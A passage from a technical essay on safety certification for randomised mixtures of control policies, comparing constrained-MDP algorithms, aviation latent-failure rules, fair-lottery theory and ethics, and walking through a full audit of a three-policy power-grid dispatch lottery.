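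Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, make the same objection to mixtures. The guarantee holds only on average over the draw, and any single policy may violate the limits significantly. They also mention a practical drawback, which is that the operator has to store every policy from training. Their comparison of methods includes these results, where ε is the permitted error:

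| Method | Number of limits | Computation grows like | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, first method | One | 1/ε⁶ | Runs must be able to start in any state |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | Runs have a fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, single-loop method | Several | 1/ε^3.5 | Future rewards and costs count for less |

Halving the error therefore multiplies the computation by 64 for the first method, about 1,000 for the second and about 11 for the third.

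These methods remove the draw between policies, but the final policy still chooses actions at random. In the example with the cautious and risky actions, the best policy within the limit takes the risky action with probability 1/4. A last-iterate method converges towards that policy, which behaves like the lottery. The guarantee is an improvement for an operator who deploys the last policy from training, since the algorithm in the table might have stopped in round 1. It isn't enough for someone who wants every random choice to lead to an expected cost of at most 1.

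Li and colleagues go further with their 2026 algorithm. They prove that, with high probability, every policy it runs stays within the limits, even during training, though these are still limits on expected cost. The algorithm needs a policy that is already known to be safe, with costs strictly below the limits. Before each run, it calculates an upper bound U on the expected cost of the policy it would like to try. If U exceeds the limit τ, it makes a random choice between the two policies, and picks the safe one with probability

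(U − τ) / (U − γ)

where γ is the safe policy's cost. It follows the chosen policy for the whole run.

With U = 4, τ = 1 and γ = 0, this probability is 3/4. The algorithm then runs the same lottery between a cautious and a risky policy, and the lottery counts as one executed policy in the proof. The guarantee is therefore ex ante, meaning it holds on average before the policy is drawn. Suppose the first training run has ten steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, the limit on expected total cost is 1, and the safe policy has zero cost. The algorithm has no information about costs yet, so it uses the safe policy with probability 90% and otherwise takes every action at random. This meets the limit on average because even the worst policy has a total cost of at most 10.

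If the safe policy's cost is unknown, the algorithm first estimates it by running the policy repeatedly, and the guarantee still holds. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm has to search for one and may break the limits while searching, but the total violation stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the length of training.

### How aviation limits hidden failures

Aircraft certifiers face a similar choice. An aircraft may have a *latent failure*, one that nobody detects when it occurs. Most aircraft of a given type don't have it, so the average risk can be tiny even if the few that do are in serious danger.

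The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration for airliners and other large aircraft, limits both kinds of risk. Any failure condition that would be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable", meaning that engineers don't expect it to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type. It also must not result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA added further conditions for catastrophes that need two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that

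- further protection against faults is impractical;
- once any single latent failure has occurred, the average probability of catastrophe from the remaining failures is "remote";
- the latent failures that could combine with each active failure have a total probability of at most 1/1000.

The rule defines "extremely improbable" and "remote" in words. The customary figures in guidance are averages of about one in a billion and one in 100,000 per flight hour. With those figures, the limits work as follows for a hypothetical latent failure:

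| Flights with the latent failure | Risk per flight hour on those flights | Average risk per flight hour | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | Remaining risk |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | Total latent probability |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | Average risk |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | None |

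The first row is a case of dilution. A limit on average risk alone would allow it, but the rule forbids it because passengers on the affected flights face a million times the average risk. None of the three limits makes the others unnecessary.

For a lottery, these conditions would limit the average risk, the risk of each policy, and the total weight of all policies that exceed the ex ante floor. The last limit has to be a total because capping each policy's weight separately would let a developer include ten dangerous policies instead of one. The FAA similarly chose a sum so that manufacturers account for the combined probability of all the latent failures.

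The FAA first proposed a limit of 1/1000 on every significant latent failure that was impractical to eliminate. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would apply even if a catastrophe needed four or five failures at once. The agency moved the general limit into its guidance and kept a binding limit for cases where one more failure would be catastrophic. It also decided that manufacturers don't have to eliminate a latent failure or shorten its duration if the system still meets its limits on catastrophic and hazardous conditions assuming the failure has already happened. That assumption is like assuming that the lottery has already drawn a particular policy, which is the ex post test.

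The comparison is limited because aircraft manufacturers try to prevent latent failures, whereas the parties would put a dangerous policy into the lottery on purpose. That is a reason to be at least as strict as the aviation rule. Under that rule's first condition, the parties would have to show that no safer policy could do the job before they admit a dangerous one.

### Lotteries in which every outcome is acceptable

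Economists who study random allocation usually want a lottery to be fair on average without ever producing a forbidden result. Suppose two power plants should each be offline for maintenance half the time, but must never be offline together. Choosing one plant at random each week to take offline meets both aims. Tossing a separate coin for each plant would give the same averages, but take both offline a quarter of the time.

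Eric Budish, Yeon-Koo Che and colleagues studied when this is possible in general in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (2013). They start with a table of the probability that each person receives each item, and quotas that the table meets on average. They show that a lottery over allocations can produce those probabilities and meet every quota in every outcome if the quotas can be sorted into two families. Within each family, the groups covered by any two quotas must either not overlap or have one inside the other.

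This can fail with three power plants. Suppose each should be offline half the time, and no two may be offline together. On average, each pair has one plant offline, which meets the quota. But an acceptable outcome has at most one of the three plants offline, and the averages add up to one and a half, so no lottery over acceptable outcomes can produce them. Two families aren't enough here because the three pairs all overlap and none is inside another, so each pair needs its own family.

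Limits on expected cost cause the same trouble for policies. In the first table of this section, the only deterministic policy within the limit is the cautious one. Any reward above 2 requires some weight on the risky policy, so a lottery over acceptable deterministic policies can't produce the averages the parties want. They have to accept a smaller reward, find better safe policies, or relax the ex post floor.

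Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, relax the ex post requirement. They study how to allocate items that can't be split so that nobody prefers someone else's share. When two people want one item, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other, but a coin toss is free of envy before the result is known. Their algorithm produces a lottery with no envy before the draw. After the draw, any envy one person has of another would disappear if one item were removed from the other's share. These two guarantees can't be combined with a strong requirement of economic efficiency. A safety agreement could use the same structure, with a strict limit on the average and a looser limit on each policy.

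### Ex ante and ex post views in ethics

Philosophers and economists also disagree about whether to judge a risky choice by people's prospects or by the results. Peter Diamond gave a classic argument for prospects in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them, even though one of them goes without either way.

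In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick applies this way of thinking to safety. He imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of death. Each child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so Frick thinks it can be justified to each of them, although about 1,000 children will die.

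This argument supports admitting a risky policy if everyone exposed to the risk also expects to gain from it. Many lotteries over policies don't meet that condition. A clinic with six hours of battery power may gain little from the risky policy's higher reward and suffer most from a long blackout, so an average over the draw doesn't show that the lottery is in the clinic's interest.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve (2013) defend the opposite view in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* They argue that if a person knows they would prefer one option whatever the full facts turned out to be, they should choose it now. Suppose a party would reject the risky policy if it saw that policy alone. Excluding the risky policy makes no difference if the draw selects the cautious one, and the party would prefer to have excluded it if the draw selects the risky one. On this principle, the party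 should exclude the risky policy from the start.

But full information would include not only the draw but also the weather, equipment faults and everything else that decides whether a blackout happens. A policy with a permitted 0.2% risk would then look unacceptable in the months when it was going to fail. The ex post floor in this section is applied after the draw but before those other chance events, which makes it what economists call an *interim* judgement. Neither ethical view directly implies this floor, so its supporters need a separate reason to treat the draw differently from the weather.

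The best reasons for requiring every policy to meet each hard floor are that the operator controls the draw and can learn its result before any harm occurs. Someone who knows that a dangerous policy is running and can still stop it is in a different position from someone facing an unpredictable storm. These reasons are strongest when one draw lasts for years or covers a whole fleet. They are much weaker when the system redraws often, nobody can act on the result, and separate draws apply to different places. These differences are grounds for using different rules in different lotteries.

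### The rule for each type of floor

| Type of floor | Rule if judged before the draw | Rule if judged after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Something must never happen | Every policy must meet it | Every policy must meet it |
| Limit on the worst-case loss | Every policy must meet it | Every policy must meet it |
| Limit on a probability or expected cost | The weighted average must meet it | Every policy must meet it |
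| Limit on variance or expected shortfall | The lottery's recalculated figure must meet it | Every policy must meet it, which doesn't guarantee that the lottery does |
| Probability limit at every point of a run | The limit must hold for someone who can't see the draw | Every policy must meet it at every point it can reach |

For the first two types, the parties don't need to settle the dispute, because both positions exclude the same policies. A party that wants protection from dilution can therefore ask for an almost-sure floor, such as "no outage lasts longer than twelve hours", wherever one is achievable.

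When a hard floor limits a probability or an expected cost, every policy in the lottery should meet it by default. The main argument for admitting a policy that fails the floor is a higher average reward, but by definition the parties won't trade a hard floor for other benefits. The default should be strictest where one draw lasts a long time or controls many systems. If no policy qualifies, the parties can openly loosen the floor or adopt the mixed rule from aviation.

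The mixed rule needs three limits. For the blackout floor, the parties might limit the lottery's average risk to 0.2% a month, each policy's risk to 1%, and the total weight of policies with a risk above 0.2% to 5%. This excludes the policy that fails 10% of the time, whatever its weight. A policy with a 1% risk could enter with a weight of 5%, and if the others fail 0.1% of the time, the lottery's average risk would be 0.145%. The agreement also has to state how long a random choice must last before these limits apply to its result. Otherwise a developer could avoid the 1% limit by presenting the whole lottery as one randomised policy.

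## A worked check of one lottery from start to finish

A grid operator proposes to draw one of three dispatch policies at the start of each month and follow it all month. Policies A and B come from earlier examples. Policy A, with weight 0.5, always schedules 5 hours of cuts. Policy B, with weight 0.4, schedules no cuts but has a 5% chance of a 10-hour blackout. The new policy C, with weight 0.1, also schedules no cuts but has a 2% chance of a 20-hour blackout.

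The parties have agreed on four requirements for the hours without power in a month:

- The mean is at most 5 hours.
- No month exceeds 10 hours. This is a hard floor.
- The variance is at most 5.
- The average over the worst 10% of months is at most 6 hours.

If the draw is independent of the state of the grid and every month starts from the same conditions, any limit on the mean or the worst case that every policy meets also holds for the lottery. The certifier can therefore check these limits one policy at a time. The variance and the tail average need a separate calculation for the lottery.

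### Policy C breaks the floor

C has a lower mean (0.4 hours) and a lower average over its worst tenth of months (4 hours) than A or B. But its variance is 7.84, and its 20-hour blackout is twice as long as the floor allows. Since C has a positive weight, the lottery breaks the floor too, even though blackouts under the lottery exceed 10 hours in only 0.1 × 2% = 0.2% of months.

A slightly different floor would have let C into the lottery. If the parties had allowed 1% of months to exceed 10 hours, the lottery would have passed easily, although C alone would have failed because 2% of its months exceed that limit. The parties would then have had to decide whether the limit applied to the lottery as a whole before the draw or to the chosen policy after it.

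Real grid rules contain limits of this kind. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' binding *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* allows outages to exceed 12 hours in up to 1% of simulations. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, describes this criterion in its *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) as a maximum outage of less than 12 hours across all simulated outcomes, which sounds like a hard limit. A certifier should therefore work from the rule rather than a summary.

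Whether the proposed lottery passes a limit also depends on the length of a run. It exceeds 10 hours in 0.2% of months, but with a new draw every month, about 2.4% of years contain at least one such month. It would therefore pass a 1% limit counted by month but fail one counted by year.

Here the floor has no tolerance, so the certifier rejects C. Baier and colleagues' tool can explain such a rejection by extracting a small part of the model that breaks the requirement by itself. For C, that part would be the chain of events leading to the 20-hour blackout.

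### A and B pass alone and fail together

Without C, the remaining weights add up to 0.9. Dividing them by 0.9 gives A a weight of 5/9 and B a weight of 4/9. The mean is now 3.0 hours and the longest outage is 10 hours, so the lottery meets the first two requirements.

The lottery fails the other two tests, although A and B each pass all four on their own. Its variance is 7.11. The average of the policies' own variances accounts for 2.11, and the gap between their means adds 5.00, which is enough to reach the limit by itself. The worst 10% of months, made up of the 2.2% with a 10-hour blackout and another 7.8% with 5 hours of cuts, average 6.11 hours.

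Regulators' standards mostly avoid this problem. The Texas rule limits the expected number of outages to one in ten years, and it limits the share of simulations in which outages exceed a length or size threshold. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Council sets resource adequacy thresholds for Ninth Power Plan* (2025) sets four limits, all of which an adequate Pacific Northwest power system must meet. The first is an average of at most 0.2 shortfalls a year. The others require that in 39 years out of 40, shortfalls last no more than eight hours, peak at no more than 1,200 megawatts and total no more than 9,600 megawatt-hours.

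All of these are limits on expected values or probabilities. If two policies both met one of the two standards, a lottery between them would meet it too, provided that each draw lasted for the whole simulated year.

### Reduce the weight of B

Let w be the weight of B. From the earlier formulas, the lottery meets the two remaining limits if

25w − 20.25w² ≤ 5 and 5 + 2.5w ≤ 6

The tail limit allows w up to 0.40, and the variance limit allows it up to about 0.251. (Both limits also hold if w is above about 0.984, but A would then run only about once in five years, which gives its supporters almost nothing.) The variance limit is stricter, so the parties settle on a weight of 1/4 for B and 3/4 for A.

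The table shows the whole audit, with all figures based on hours per month.

| Requirement | Form | A, B, C alone | Proposed lottery | C removed | B reduced to 1/4 | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 5 | Expected value, carries over | 5, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.74 | 3.00 | 3.875 | Pass |
| No month above 10 | Worst case, carries over | 5, 10, 20 | 20 (fails) | 10 | 10 | Pass |
| Variance at most 5 | Recalculate | 0, 4.75, 7.84 | 7.79 (fails) | 7.11 (fails) | 4.98 | Pass |
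| Worst-tenth average at most 6 | Recalculate | 5, 5, 4 | 6.30 (fails) | 6.11 (fails) | 5.63 | Pass |

The last step leaves the party that prefers B worse off. It raises mean hours without power from 3.0 to 3.875 a month, or 10.5 more hours a year, and lowers the share of months with no cuts from 42% to 24%. But it also lowers the chance of a 10-hour blackout from 2.2% to 1.25% a month.

That party has a good argument for reopening the variance limit, since about 72% of the final lottery's variance comes from months in which nobody loses power. The parties could instead limit the expected squared excess over 5 hours. This is 0 for A and 1.25 for B, so a limit of 1.25 would hold for any weights. Only the tail limit would then restrict B's weight, and a weight of 0.40 on B would bring the mean down to 3.2 hours.

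### Turn the weights into a draw

The final weights leave little room for error. If B's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.252, the variance exceeds 5.

A weight of exactly 1/4 is easy to produce. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020), which deals with draws such as assigning judges to cases, describes the standard technique of repeating each candidate's name in proportion to its probability. Here that means four equally likely tickets, three for A and one for B.

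Some public lotteries only approximate the intended probabilities. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) studies how to select panels of people by lot when the number of possible panels is enormous. Organisers can sample a long list of panels and then draw one of them in public. With a pool of 1,000 people and a list of 10,000 panels, a person's chance of selection may be off by up to 2.5%. An error of 2.5 percentage points in B's favour would raise the variance of the grid lottery to 5.34.

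The parties also need to be able to check that nobody rigged the draw. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, gives a procedure that the Internet Engineering Task Force developed for choosing committee members among volunteers. Adapted to the grid, it works as follows:

1. Publish the numbered list of tickets and do not change it afterwards.
2. Publish the exact calculation that will pick a ticket, and name the public sources of randomness whose future results will go into it. State what happens if one of them is late or cancelled.
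3. When the results are out, publish them with the calculation, so that anyone can repeat it.
4. Allow a fixed time for complaints, after which the result is final.

Eastlake recommends government lotteries as sources and warns against stock prices because they have caused disputes over which figure to use. For a grid, the source must also be unrelated to the weather or power demand.

If it is unclear whether a volunteer is eligible, Eastlake advises leaving the name on the list and skipping it if it comes up. In a ten-ticket draw that still included C, this rule would give A and B the weights 5/9 and 4/9, which fail two of the requirements. The parties therefore have to settle which policies may enter before they publish the tickets.

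The draw has to take place before the month begins to allow time for complaints. If customers use more or less power because they know which policy is coming, the certificates for A and B must account for that.

### What the certificate should record

The lottery's certificate should allow someone else to repeat the audit. It should record the weights, the source of randomness, the time of each draw, how long each result lasts and the exact version of each policy.

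The certificate must also name the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it does not have to describe the whole world. The Texas grid rule, for example, requires ERCOT to file its assumptions before each assessment, including the weather years it will simulate, new and retiring power plants, how well plants withstand bad weather, and anything else that would affect the results. Interested parties then have at least 30 days to comment.

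For each policy, four numbers are enough to repeat the calculations in this example:

| Policy | Mean hours | Mean squared hours | Expected hours above 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lottery | 3.875 | 20 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The last row is the weighted average of the other two. The variance is 20 − 3.875², or 4.98, and the tail average is 5 + 0.0625/0.1, or 5.63.

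To show that the variance is low enough, the certifier needs a lower bound on the mean, not just an upper bound. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, so for a given mean square, a lower mean gives a higher variance. With a mean square of 20, the certifier has to prove that the lottery's mean is at least 3.873 hours.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) provide certificates with both upper and lower bounds in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. They point out that verification programs can be wrong because of bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors or faults in software the programs depend on. Their certificates attach numbers to each state of the model, and a much simpler program checks a few inequalities between each state and its possible successors. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that this checker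 is sound. The certificates cover expected totals and the probability of reaching a set of states. All four numbers in the table take one of these forms if the state includes the hours already lost that month.

The certificate should also define the tail average precisely. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that most definitions agree when losses vary continuously but can differ when they come in jumps, as they do here. Take the lottery with weights 5/9 and 4/9, where the worst tenth of months begins at 5 hours:

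| What the average includes | Result | Limit of 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All months with at least 5 hours | 5.19 | Pass |
| Exactly the worst 10% of months | 6.11 | Fail |
| Only months with more than 5 hours | 10 | Fail |

This audit uses the middle definition, for which *Expected Shortfall* gives a formula.

### When to check again

Every weight for B between 0 and 0.25 meets all four requirements, so the certifier can approve that whole range in advance. The parties can then move weight from B to A without a new check.

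European law uses a similar idea. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a high-risk system should undergo a new assessment when a change may affect its compliance or when its intended purpose changes. Systems that keep learning in use are exempt if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

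For the grid lottery, the main cases are:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| B's weight moves within 0 to 0.25 | Nothing |
| B's weight rises above 0.25 | Variance and tail average |
| A new policy enters | All four numbers for that policy, then the lottery's variance and tail average |
| A policy leaves | Variance and tail average with the new weights |
| An engineer modifies a policy | The same as for a new policy |
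| The world model changes | All four numbers for every policy, then the whole audit |
| The source of randomness changes | Whether the weights are still exact and independent of the grid |
| Draws become rarer, or one draw covers several grids | Any requirement that covers more than one month or one grid |

Small changes in the model can matter. If B's risk of a blackout rises from 5% to 5.3%, the lottery's variance and B's variance both exceed 5.

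Demand forecasts can change for political reasons. In August 2026, officials in Texas said that a pause on connecting new data centres could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). The Texas rule requires an assessment at least every three years, covering both the current grid and the one expected three years later. A lottery with this little slack needs a new check on a fixed schedule and whenever the demand forecast changes.
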